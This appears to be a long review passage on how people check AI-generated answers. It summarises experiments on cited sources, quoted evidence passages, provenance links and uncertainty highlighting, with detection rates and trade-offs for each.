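*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports detection rates from an experiment. The researchers first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and several avoided its mistakes by opening sources. One question involved putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number on each square after it. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until a source showed the error.

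In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta answered four of the eight wrong. Half of its answers came with an explanation of up to a paragraph, and half came with three clickable sources, so each participant saw every combination of correctness, explanation and sources once. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and Perplexity found the sources, which were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Participants could open the sources but could not search the web.

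| What people saw | Correct-acceptance rate | Detection rate | Minutes on a right answer | Minutes on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 1.05 | 0.89 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 1.24 | 1.39 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 1.30 | 1.44 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources alone raised the share of wrong answers people caught by ten percentage points, and people also accepted more of the right answers. Kim and colleagues do not report the rise on right answers as significant on its own, but they did find that sources affected right and wrong answers significantly differently. When an answer had both sources and an explanation, people caught hardly more errors than when it had neither, so the explanation cancelled most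 of the benefit of the sources.

With sources, people spent half a minute longer on a wrong answer and about eleven seconds longer on a right one. Over 100 answers, half of them wrong, they would spend about 35 extra minutes, catch five more errors and accept three more right answers. That is roughly four minutes for each additional correct judgement.

The best version depends on how often the AI is right. In the experiment, where half of the answers were wrong, sources alone gave the highest overall accuracy, at 52.6%. If the rates in the table held at other levels of AI accuracy, sources plus an explanation would do better than sources alone once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. At 90%, overall accuracy would be 74% with both and 69% with sources alone, even though more errors get through with both.

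Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' study contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants caught 30.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 16.7% of those with consistent explanations. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, and there were only three, so something else about those questions may account for part of the difference. Still, the result suggests that explanations help readers catch errors when they contain something readers can see is wrong.

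Both findings may be correct, but for different parts of the same process. A citation nobody opens can affect readers only by its appearance, which is the same whether the link is random or good. In Ding's experiment, people examined about a tenth of the cited answers, and the site then showed them a web address but not necessarily the page. Kim's participants opened at least one source for about a quarter of the answers that had sources, and the page often contained the right answer. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants caught the error 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% of the time if they did not. Forty-five participants wrote that they had rejected answers that conflicted with the sources.

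Participants in Kim's experiment also reported higher confidence in their final answers when sources were present, even on questions where Theta was wrong. Twenty-nine wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no sources. No group saw irrelevant or broken links, so the ten-point gain combines the effects of how sources look and what they contain. Kim and colleagues warn that such links would presumably not help and could make matters worse. An experiment that combined Ding's random links with Kim's known right and wrong answers could test this.

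The comparison between people who clicked and people who did not is also limited because participants chose whether to open a source, so those who did may have been more careful anyway. They spent about twice as long on the question (2.11 minutes versus 1.08). Even after opening a source that was usually accurate, people accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

### How often people open the sources

Outside experiments, people open cited sources far less often. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) used browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to tracking. They made 68,879 different Google searches in March 2025, and 12,593 of these produced an AI summary. People clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of their visits to such pages. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without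 one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

The 1% figure is an imperfect measure of how often readers check sources. Many searches are for trivial things, and someone who already knows roughly what the answer is may have no reason to click. Pew Research Center also probably missed some clicks, because it reconstructed the summaries by rerunning the searches in April and recorded only the first three links in each. The searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't, so the summaries may not account for the whole drop from 15% to 8%. But even if the true click rate were several times higher than 1%, readers would still open the cited sources in only a small minority of cases.

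People check sources more when researchers watch them more closely. In Kim's online experiment, participants opened a source on 26% of the answers that had any, compared with 64% in the same team's think-aloud study, where a researcher was present. Link-opening rates from a laboratory are therefore a poor guide to what people do at home. Kim and colleagues also note that participants rarely clicked source links in an earlier experiment with medical questions, described in the section on highlighted uncertainty.

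Experts also open few of the sources that answer engines cite. The 21 participants in *Search Engines in the AI Era* asked questions in their own fields and about debated issues, alternating between Google and an answer engine. They clicked 3.8 results per search in Google and about one source per answer in the answer engines. One participant said, "I'll just see that there is a source. That's it. I don't verify it." Part of the difference in clicks is unavoidable, since Google users have to open a page to read anything, while answer engines give them text to read.

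The same study found that people checked fewer sources when a question fitted their own view. On debated issues, the researchers phrased some questions to fit the participant's view and others to oppose it. Participants clicked 0.48 sources on average when the question fitted their view and 1.72 when it did not. At least half of their searches on questions that fitted their view led to no clicks. Answer engines also tended to side with the question, so people were least likely to check answers that told them what they already believed. A source link won't help readers catch an error in such an answer unless something else makes them doubt it.

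The 16 participants in Visani Scozzi and colleagues' think-aloud study were academic researchers, who had more reason than most people to be careful, but six said they put off verification until they needed the information for a paper, a thesis or a dataset. Others judged sources by appearance. One was reassured when references in academic format appeared on the screen. Others found titles that seemed relevant, then opened the papers and saw that they did not support the claims. Some participants who had met invented references checked every new one, while others checked less after a successful check. One researcher checked a quotation from ChatGPT, found its two halves in separate sentences of the same paragraph, and then accepted the next two quotations without looking them up.

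## Quoted passages and links from claims to evidence

Quoted passages and provenance links spare the reader the search through a cited document, but the system now decides which evidence the reader sees.

### How a system picks the evidence

The simplest method ranks passages by the words they share with the claim. BM25, a formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, scores each paragraph of a document this way. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, and each repetition of a word adds less than the one before. The formula also lowers the scores of long paragraphs, because they are more likely to match words by chance. The system shows the paragraphs with the highest scores.

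*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SciLire, a tool for turning scientific papers into tables. A researcher can call up the three paragraphs that best match an answer, with the shared words in bold. SciLire finds these paragraphs with BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the answer. For the claim that library visits rose 20% in 2025, BM25 would probably give a high score to the sentence "The service recorded 54,000 visits in 2025" in the council's review, because it shares "visits" and "2025". If the review had said "Footfall reached 54,000 last year", BM25 might have ranked that sentence below a paragraph about school visits. SciLire also scores how closely the text of each cell matches the paper. Both features depend on wording, so a number copied from the wrong experiment could match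 the paper perfectly.

Verbatim quotation is stricter, because a program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source. The reader then only has to check that the answer has not taken them out of context. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, had GPT-4 write answers mostly out of word-for-word quotations, which made up 82% of the words, and then rewrite them more and more freely. If Q stands for the quotations behind a sentence and u for the sentence, the versions differ as follows:

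- **Quoted:** u repeats Q word for word, with a few linking words.
- **Paraphrased:** u gives the same information as Q in other words (Q ⇔ u).
- **Entailed:** u follows from Q but may leave parts of Q out (Q ⇒ u).
- **Abstractive:** u may also contain claims that no quotation supports.

People found the freer answers up to 200% more useful, but the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50%, and people took up to three times as long to check the cited information. Most systems that cite sources aim for entailment, which by definition allows omissions. For example, "The drug helped most patients" follows from a passage saying that the drug helped most patients and harmed a few.

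For data tables, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) used a different method in *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*. They had models write the name of a table field, such as "visits_2025", wherever a value belonged, and an ordinary program then filled in the value. This prevents the model from mistyping values, and a reader can point at a number to see which field it came from. In reports on basketball games, the models chose the right field more than 99% of the time. A program that searched the table for matching numbers afterwards got only 35% to 46% right, since several fields can hold the same value.

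This method assumes that the table is correct. With the library's spreadsheet, it would print 60,000 and accurately link it to the 2025 total. The model still writes the words around the numbers, so it could write "fell" where visits rose.

For ordinary prose, a system can split the answer into claims and look for a source passage that supports each one. *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) used GPT-4 to summarise a doctor's note, split the summary into claims and match each claim to words in the note. When a patient points at "an abnormal heart sound" in the summary, the interface highlights the doctor's shorthand for a heart murmur. A claim without a link may have no basis in the note.

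The matching step can go wrong too. When doctors reviewed 159 of these links, they judged 129 fully correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong. Checking a typical 300-word note and its 150-word summary took them 10 to 25 minutes, so checking the links may take longer than reading the note. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a similar process for summaries of several documents. The process scores how similar each summary sentence is to each source sentence, retrieves evidence and then judges the summary claim by claim.

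### Omissions and scattered evidence

All these methods start from what the answer says and look for matching text, so they don't check for omissions. Suppose the council's review also reported that a flood had closed the main library for two months, and the AI's report left this out. Every sentence in the report could still link to a passage that supports it, and a reader who opened only those passages would not learn about the flood.

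Answers that draw on many parts of a document are also hard to support with a few passages. The claim that Mill Road is the busiest branch depends on the figures for every branch, so a quotation giving Mill Road's figure alone would look like support but prove little. No passage can be quoted to support a claim that the review mentions no complaints. To confirm either claim, the reader has to go back to the document.

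### Passages, explanations and the full document compared

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, tested how three kinds of support affect people's ability to catch errors. They had a model fill in five fields for each of three news articles about protecting threatened animals: the location of the study, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. All fifteen answers were accurate, so the researchers had the model write plausible wrong answers too, then edited these to match the right ones in format and detail. One right answer was that leaving out carrion for predators had cut attacks on the nests of capercaillie, a large grouse, from 53% to 22%. The wrong version was that breeding success had risen by 35% and predator sightings had dropped by 70%.

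The participants were 162 people in the United States, recruited online and divided into three groups of 54. On average, 30% of the answers they judged were wrong. One group had the full article as a searchable PDF. Another had the three paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest for the answer and its field. The third had an explanation written by the same model that had produced the answers. The last two groups could not open the article.

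| Support | Seconds per correct judgement | Accuracy | Acceptance rate | Detection rate (derived) | Correct-acceptance rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 91% |
| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 84% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | about 98% |

The last two columns are derived from the average accuracy and acceptance rates. If *c* is accuracy, *a* the acceptance rate, *d* the detection rate and *h* the correct-acceptance rate, and 30% of the answers are wrong, then

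*c* = 0.7*h* + 0.3*d*

*a* = 0.7*h* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *d* = (*c* − *a* + 0.3) / 0.6, and adding them gives *h* = (*c* + *a* − 0.3) / 1.4. These results are approximate because the averages are rounded and the share of wrong answers may not have been exactly 30% in every group. Irons and colleagues confirmed the main difference in their own analysis, finding that the explanation group caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups.

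The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made very different mistakes. Given 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, people with the full article would accept about 8 wrong answers and reject 6 right ones. People with passages would accept 6 wrong answers and reject 11 right ones, and people with explanations would accept 18 wrong answers and reject only one right one. If these rates also held for a more accurate AI, the explanation group would be more accurate than the full-article group once the AI was right more than about 82% of the time, but it would still accept most of the wrong answers.

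Passages therefore saved about 13 seconds per judgement without lowering the detection rate. But the times cover only correct judgements, which may make the explanation look faster than it was. By the derived rates, rejections of wrong answers made up about 15% of correct judgements in the explanation group, compared with 26% for the full article and 29% for passages. Rejecting a wrong answer may take longer than accepting a right one. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people spent longer on wrong answers when sources were present. The explanation group may therefore have been faster partly because it caught fewer errors.

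The poor result for explanations also depends on how the researchers produced them. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had prompted the model to "justify why this answer is appropriate". For some wrong answers, the model explained why they were wrong anyway, and the researchers kept those explanations. People with explanations trusted the AI that had supplied the answers more than the other groups did (5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 with the full article and 4.3 with passages). They trusted their supporting information no more than the other groups trusted theirs, and confidence in the judgements was the same in all three groups. The experiment tested explanations from a model prompted to argue for an answer, so its results may not apply to every kind of explanation.

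Irons and colleagues then separated simple answers (the location and the technology) from synthesized ones, which were lists or summaries (the threats, the main finding and the recommended actions). The kind of support made no significant difference to accuracy on simple answers. On synthesized answers, people were more accurate with the full article than with either the explanation or passages, but the difference between the full article and passages was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

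People with explanations accepted the most synthesized answers, and people with passages accepted the fewest. Irons and colleagues speculate that people rejected an answer when the passages were not enough to confirm it. This would explain why people with passages rejected so many right answers overall, although the comparison was exploratory. They also cite an earlier study in which people who worked from extracts were faster but missed more key information.

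Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to ordinary use. The researchers dropped an article from a participant's results if the participant had opened the support for fewer than four of its five answers or, in the full-article group, had never opened the article. The results therefore describe people who look at the evidence, which most users of AI search seldom do. Also, no participant had both a passage and a link to the full document, a combination that products can offer and that may be better than either alone.

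### Timed studies of finer links

In three other experiments, people were faster with links to phrases or table fields, but the effect on errors was different each time.

Kambhamettu and colleagues asked 20 people, many of them from a hospital's patient advisory council, to answer questions about medical notes with the help of AI summaries. Some summaries contained real GPT-4 errors. One said the doctor had requested more tests to monitor blood pressure, but according to the note, the patient's hypertension was stable and current treatment should continue. Participants had to select every correct option in multiple-choice questions, so to answer well they had to notice where the summary and the note disagreed.

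When the summary contained errors, participants answered 70% of questions correctly with links (28 of 40) and 12.5% without (5 of 40). They were also faster with links, taking 1.8 minutes per question compared with 2.9. On summaries that doctors had verified, participants answered 90% correctly with links and 75% without, a difference that was not significant. Participants were no more confident with links, although an aid can raise confidence without improving judgement.

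The gain is probably close to a best case, because the notes were short, the questions concerned the points where the summaries went wrong, and following a link could take the reader straight to the contradiction. The outcome measured was also whether readers answered questions about the note correctly, which is close to, but not the same as, how often they detected errors.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues asked 60 people to decide whether reports of basketball games agreed with a table of official statistics. Each person judged four reports, two with references to the table and two without, and earned extra for correct answers. The researchers created errors by replacing one reference with another whose value was close to the true one. In a practice example, the report credited Stephen Curry with 38 points when he had scored 37. Pointing at the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point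 shooting percentage.

With references, people took about 20% less time per report (1.98 minutes against 2.50) but found errors equally often. They were also slightly more confident (4.63 out of 5 against 4.44). The statistics were on the screen in both conditions, and people had a reason to search them, so the references mostly replaced work they would have done anyway. All the errors were wrong numbers, so the experiment did not test whether references make readers less likely to notice a wrong word beside a correct number.

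Links can also make wrong answers more convincing. In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), models marked the key facts in a question and used matching marks wherever those facts appeared in the worked answer, and the interface showed the marks as coloured highlights. With highlights, people took 47 seconds to check an answer instead of 62 and recognised right answers more accurately, but they were also more likely to believe wrong ones.

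These results may differ because the links connect different things. A link to a doctor's note can lead the reader to text that contradicts the summary, whereas the colours in *HoT* connect the answer to facts the reader has already supplied. The colours show that the answer mentions a fact, but not that it reasons correctly from it. An answer that multiplied the right numbers when it should have added them could be highlighted in the same way as a correct one.

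### Finding enough evidence

Passages chosen by word overlap may not contain everything an answer depends on. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, propose a test for whether they do. Part of a text is "verifiable provenance" for an answer if the model gives an equivalent answer to the same question when it sees only that part. It is minimal if removing any one sentence from it changes the answer.

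The tool BLIP divides the text into blocks, discards the unnecessary ones, then removes unnecessary sentences from the rest. On five sets of questions about papers, contracts and other documents, the final passages averaged 3% to 12% of the text. Finding them cost slightly more than asking the original question. Asking a model to point to its evidence worked much less well. The sentences picked by three models from 2024 and 2025 reproduced the answer only 53% to 74% of the time.

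The test shows that a passage is enough for the model to reach its answer, not that the answer is right. If the model misreads a sentence, BLIP can return that sentence, which may help a reader see the mistake. BLIP helps less when the model has ignored something. If the model overlooked a footnote that corrects a figure, removing the footnote does not change the answer, so BLIP leaves it out. In the library example, a model that added up the 2025 rows itself would need all thirteen to reach 60,000, so a minimal passage would include both copies of June, and an attentive reader could spot the duplicate.

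Lin and colleagues developed BLIP partly for journalists who extract the names of officers from police records on the use of force. They asked eight people to rate evidence for answers about police, legal, financial and scientific documents. BLIP's passages averaged 4.75 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity of meaning. Participants said BLIP's passages contained the right amount of information 82% of the time, compared with about 21% for the others. Still, one passage named the "involved officer" without making clear whether he had used force.

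Without a good passage, people went back to keyword search and skimmed about 18 matches. That suggests BLIP could save time, but the researchers did not time the checking or count how many wrong answers people caught. They estimated from the length of the passages that BLIP cuts human review effort to between 3% and 12% of the document.

### Showing what the answer left out

A system can also check the source for claims that the answer omits. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that does this for questions about research papers. It extracts the claims in each paper in advance, picks those relevant to the user's question and compares them with the claims in the AI's answer. Teal cards show claims that appear in both, and red cards show claims from the papers that the answer omits. A bar shows how many of the relevant claims the answer covers.

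This makes some omissions visible, but only if the model extracted the missing claim and considered it relevant. In tests, the extraction step recovered 88% of the claims that human annotators had marked in biomedical abstracts and 62% of the claims that an older model had generated for another set of scientific paragraphs.

In the experiment, 26 scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on missions to Mars, and the other defended one of the papers against likely criticism. Participants used PaperTrail for one task and, for the other, an interface that showed the source text behind highlighted sentences.

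Participants trusted the model less after using PaperTrail (3.68 out of 7) than after using the simpler interface (4.22), but they did not edit the drafts more. Martin-Boyle and colleagues scored how closely the words of each final version matched the draft, with 1 meaning no changes, and the averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without. Participants were about equally confident in their work with both interfaces but found PaperTrail harder to use.

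Lack of time probably explains part of this. Participants had about 20 minutes per task and four papers of 11 to 16 pages each, and PaperTrail took around 90 seconds to respond to a new question. More than half mentioned time pressure, including one who relied on the AI more because of it. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because slow responses kept them from engaging with the evidence. With only 26 people left, the study could have missed a modest change in editing.

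The editing measure is also a poor guide to errors. Correcting one wrong figure hardly changes the score, much less than rewriting a paragraph that was already right. One participant asked the chatbot several questions to check its accuracy but made no edits, and so was scored as relying on the AI completely.

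## Highlighted uncertainty

Uncertainty highlights are meant to help readers choose which statements to check, while citations and quoted passages help them check a statement they have already chosen. The highlights are based on ratings that come from very different methods, and some of these ratings have little to do with whether a statement is true.

### Where the rating comes from

A language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, so the cheapest rating already exists when the text is finished. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, turned these probabilities into scores between 0 and 1. Models usually report the logarithm of the probability, so the formula is

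uncertainty = 1 − exp(log probability)

Suppose in the library report the model gave the word "rose" a log probability of −1.2 and 60,000 a log probability of −0.02. Since exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, the uncertainty of "rose" is 0.70. For 60,000, exp(−0.02) is about 0.98, so the uncertainty is 0.02. For words of several tokens, Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the log probabilities first, which can hide an uncertain token. A word whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 would have an uncertainty of 0.57, although the last token alone would have an uncertainty of 0.90.

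With these invented values, the highlight would fall on the verb, which is correct, and miss the false total. The model could just as well have written "increased", "grew" or "climbed", and because these alternatives share the probability, each looks doubtful. The false total looks certain because the model is copying it from its own script's output, so no other number would fit. Token probability measures how predictable the wording is, so a popular misconception can also get a high probability.

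Comparing several answers gets round the problem of wording. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpanUQ*, had a model answer each question once and then 20 more times, with settings that let its answers vary. Another model judged whether each of the 20 answers supported, contradicted or did not mention a given claim from the original. The score was

uncertainty = contradicting answers ÷ (supporting + contradicting answers)

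If 12 answers supported a claim, three contradicted it and five did not mention it, the score would be 3 ÷ 15, or 0.2. An answer with "increased" supports the same claim as one with "rose", so the choice of word no longer affects the score. A sentence in the paper's illustration calls Marie Curie a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901. "Polish physicist" scores 0.08 and the date, which should be 1903, scores 0.81.

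Sampling takes 10 to 20 times as much computation as producing a single answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small add-on network, called a probe, to predict the score from the model's internal activity during a single answer. The probe adds less than 3% to the running time, but it needs access to the model's internals, which most users of commercial chatbots do not have.

Neither the sampling nor the probe compares a claim with an outside source, so they can't detect an error that the model repeats every time. Five annotators checked 2,000 of the claims for factual accuracy. Among the claims with the least disagreement between answers, 5.8% were still wrong, compared with 87.6% among those with the most disagreement.

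A system can also ask the model how confident it is, for example on a scale from 0 to 100, but models tend to be overconfident. When Zhang and colleagues had a model judge whether its own claims were true, it answered "True" for 93.8% of them, although the annotators found 18.6% of their sample wrong.

Highlights can also be based on past corrections. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2024) scored the tokens in AI-written code by how likely programmers were to change them. They gave nine programmers faulty Python code to fix, with six people working on each task, and a token's score was the share of the six who edited it. This "edit model" does not flag harmless surprises, such as an unusual variable name, unless people change them. It also misses any error that nobody noticed.

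Finally, a program can compare the output with a source. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, built a tool for script editors that looks up each quotation in its supposed source. The tool underlines word-for-word matches (scored 1.0) and close partial matches (0.8 or more) in green, looser partial matches (0.4 to 0.8) in yellow, and matches of only scattered keywords (below 0.4) in red. Of 1,340 quotations, 84 were yellow or red, and the researchers found that 79 of these were wrong. The model had invented 37, attributed 36 to the wrong source and paraphrased six. The researchers did not review the green quotations, so the number of errors the tool missed is unknown.

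### How much checking highlights can save

Suppose a report contains 20 claims, two of them wrong, and a tool highlights five claims, including one of the wrong ones. A reader who checks only the highlighted claims checks a quarter of the total and finds half of the errors, provided that each check is correct. The table compares this with other ways of choosing what to check.

| What the reader checks | Claims checked | Errors found, on average |
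|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20 | 2 |
| Five claims at random | 5 | 0.5 |
| The five highlighted claims | 5 | 1 |
| Ten claims at random | 10 | 1 |
| The highlights and five others at random | 10 | 1.33 |

Four of the five highlights are false alarms, but a highlighted claim is still twice as likely to be wrong as one picked at random. Whether the highlights help depends on what the reader would have done without them. A reader who would have checked three or four claims at random finds more errors by checking the five highlights. A reader who would have checked all 20 claims and now checks only the highlights saves a lot of time but finds half the errors instead of all of them.

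Zhang and colleagues' results allow a similar calculation for actual ratings. They ranked claims from a mid-sized open model by uncertainty, set aside the most uncertain 20% and used the annotators' verdicts to measure how many errors remained. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those error rates, with the 20% counted as highlighted.

| Source of the rating | Error rate in the other 80% | Share of all errors highlighted | Share of highlights that are wrong |
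|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on repeated answers | 10.5% | 55% | 51% |
| Token entropy (how widely the probability is spread over possible tokens) | 15.2% | 35% | 32% |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 16.1% | 31% | 29% |
| Stated confidence | 16.4% | 29% | 27% |
| Random choice | 18.6% | 20% | 19% |

The ratings that are easiest to obtain do only moderately better than chance. The probe does much better, but it still leaves almost half of the errors unmarked. The team that built the probe also made the comparison. The agreement method was at a disadvantage in that comparison because it gave every claim in an answer the same score, so it could not show which claim was doubtful.

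### Code with good and bad highlights

The coding experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues shows how much the rating matters. Thirty programmers at a large technology company each worked on three short Python tasks, starting from AI-written code that contained errors. The code was plain in one task, had its least probable tokens highlighted in another, and had highlights from the edit model in the third. The researchers set the thresholds so that the two methods highlighted similar amounts of text, 205 and 203 characters. Participants could run tests and had ten minutes per task.

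| Highlights | Average time | Tests passed | Usefulness of highlights (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3 minutes | 38.3% | – |
| Least probable tokens | 9.6 minutes | 30.0% | 2.9 |
| Edit model | 8.6 minutes | 50.0% | 3.9 |

Participants were significantly faster with the edit model than with the token probabilities. The time saved compared with plain code was marginally significant, and the differences in tests passed were not significant. The ten-minute limit probably hid part of the effect on time, because 70% of participants ran out of time with plain code or token probabilities, compared with 44% with the edit model.

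The two methods highlighted very different parts of the code. In a task to convert numbers to base 7, the token-probability method highlighted correct Python keywords such as "class", "if" and "return". The edit model highlighted a single zero, and deleting it made the code pass every test the participants could run. In another task, the token-probability method did not highlight a keyword that does not exist in Python. One participant saw a highlight every two or three lines and ignored them all.

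Participants also seem to have responded to which tokens were highlighted, not just to the colour. Of the tokens the edit model selected, they left 53.5% unchanged in plain code and 35.3% when those tokens were highlighted. Highlighting the least probable tokens made almost no difference (76.8% unchanged in plain code, 73.9% when highlighted).

The edit model had an unusual advantage because it came from people's corrections to the same code, which in effect gave it the locations of these errors. A product would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected yet, and Vasconcelos and colleagues present their result as a best case. Even so, participants rated the highlights' usefulness as only neutral on average, and several said that a highlight showed them where to look but not what was wrong.

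### Search answers with coloured figures

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, found a larger benefit. Participants chose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In a first experiment with 90 people, those using an AI search tool took about half as long as those using an ordinary search engine. But when the AI gave a wrong measurement, 47% of them chose the right car, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

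In the second experiment, 120 people used the AI tool to make three choices. One group saw plain answers, another saw figures in red if their token probability was 50% or less, and a third also saw figures with higher probabilities in green. All three groups did well on the first two choices, where the AI was usually right. On the third, where the AI's first answer often contained an error, 26% of people chose correctly with plain answers, 53% with red figures and 58% with red and green.

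The highlights worked by prompting people to ask follow-up questions, mainly when the answer was wrong. Among participants who asked for the whole comparison in a single query, only two of 19 without highlights asked a meaningful follow-up question. With highlights, five of 24 did so when the answer was right, and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. The groups' ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly.

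Spatharioti and colleagues made the highlights accurate by putting the correct measurements into the AI's instructions for every query except the first one of the third choice. The model therefore usually gave true figures with high probability, and gave its false ones with low probability. Asking again was quick and brought up the correct figure. Even with these advantages, over 40% of the people with highlights chose the wrong car. The experiment still shows that people can make good use of an accurate warning when checking is easy, but it does not show how often token probability would give one. Nobody tested what happens when a wrong figure appears in green.

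### Medical questions

Villavicencio and colleagues tested ratings closer to those a current product might show, on questions that were much harder to check. They gave 192 people without medical jobs eight yes-or-no medical questions, each with an answer written by GPT-4o-mini. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web.

One group of 48 saw no uncertainty information. Another saw one score for the whole answer, stated by the model. A third saw a diagram of the answer's main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a stated score. The fourth saw words shaded in red according to the formula above and could adjust how doubtful a word had to be to get highlighted. The detection rates below are calculated from the shares of wrong answers that people accepted.

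| Uncertainty shown | Acceptance rate | Correct-acceptance rate | Detection rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 48.3% | 65.7% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 44.9% | 61.7% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 48.1% | 64.6% |
| Words shaded in red | 73.0% | 88.6% | 42.7% | 64.8% |

Shading words significantly increased the share of answers people accepted, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Acceptance rose by about six percentage points for both right and wrong answers, with no significant difference between the two increases. This suggests that the shading made people more willing to agree with the AI without helping them see when it was wrong. Accuracy and time spent per question did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

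Participants checked outside sources less when reasoning steps had scores. They opened a link on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% without scores, and searched the web less (24.7% against 34.2%). They did not accept more of the AI's answers, but they were less confident in their own. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram in place of outside checking. Participants caught errors at practically the same rate with or without scores, so the extra links and searches without scores apparently did not help. Some participants checked carefully and still got many questions wrong, and one who reported being very confident after searching the web had scored 50%.

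These displays differ in more than their level of detail. The red shading came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from the model's own statements. The diagram also added arguments that the other groups did not see. Villavicencio and colleagues did not adjust the scores to match how often the model was right, because they wanted to test what products might realistically show. Adjusted scores might have had different effects.

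A warning can also be part of an answer's wording. Kim and colleagues tested this in an experiment on medical questions, which Villavicencio and colleagues later used as a model for their own. When answers began "I'm not sure, but...", people relied less on the AI when it was wrong. An impersonal statement that there was some uncertainty was less effective.

### Professional translators

Even accurate highlights may add little for people who have to read every sentence anyway. Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, hired 42 professional translators to study how highlights affect the correction of machine translations from English into Italian and Dutch. In the main task, 24 of them corrected medical abstracts and social media posts with one of four displays:

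- no highlights
- highlights from a model trained on errors that people had marked
- highlights from the translation model's own uncertainty, measured by how much its token probabilities varied over ten runs with random parts of the network switched off
- highlights on words that at least two of three other professionals had changed in the same translation

No kind of highlight made translators consistently faster, not even the last display, which was meant as a best case, like the edit model for code. A translator's usual speed mattered more. Two-thirds of the translators who saw highlights were slower on the medical texts than when they later worked without them, some taking up to twice as long, and two-thirds were faster on the social media posts. Sarti and colleagues think highlighted medical terms sent translators to check terminology, while highlighted style problems were quick to fix.

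The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as a missing "not" or a changed number. Translators with highlights corrected 16–20% more of them than translators without. The highlights based on the model's uncertainty covered every planted error in both languages, the best result for an uncertainty rating in these experiments. However, planted errors may raise the model's uncertainty more than its own mistakes do.

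The translators did not notice this benefit. Most said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and they did not find even the best-case highlights generally useful. One called the highlights "more of an eye distraction". Only three translators used each display in each language, so individual habits could account for some of the differences.

### Highlights that raise trust

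Some studies of highlighting measure how people feel about it rather than which errors they catch. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) showed 208 IBM employees a question, an AI-style answer and the source text. Participants first saw the answer without colours, then in six versions with colours or scores showing how well each part agreed with the source. In the first experiment, the researchers wrote an answer that was about half wrong and assigned the scores by hand. In the second, they inserted errors into a correct AI answer and had a program score each part by its similarity to the original answer. In both experiments, the scores were far more accurate than a product could count on.

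In the first experiment, average trust in the AI rose from 2.63 out of 7 without scores to between 3.21 and 3.62 with them. In the second, it rose significantly with five of the six versions. The text was the same throughout, so people trusted the system more when the scores showed that much of its answer was wrong. This may be reasonable, because a system that marks its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't.

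An exploratory analysis appears to support this. After seeing the scores, people who had first thought the answer inaccurate trusted the AI more, and those who had thought it accurate trusted it less. Do and colleagues take this as a sign that trust moved towards the right level. But only 17 people in one experiment and 13 in the other had thought the answer accurate, and groups chosen for unusually high or low first ratings tend to move towards the average anyway.

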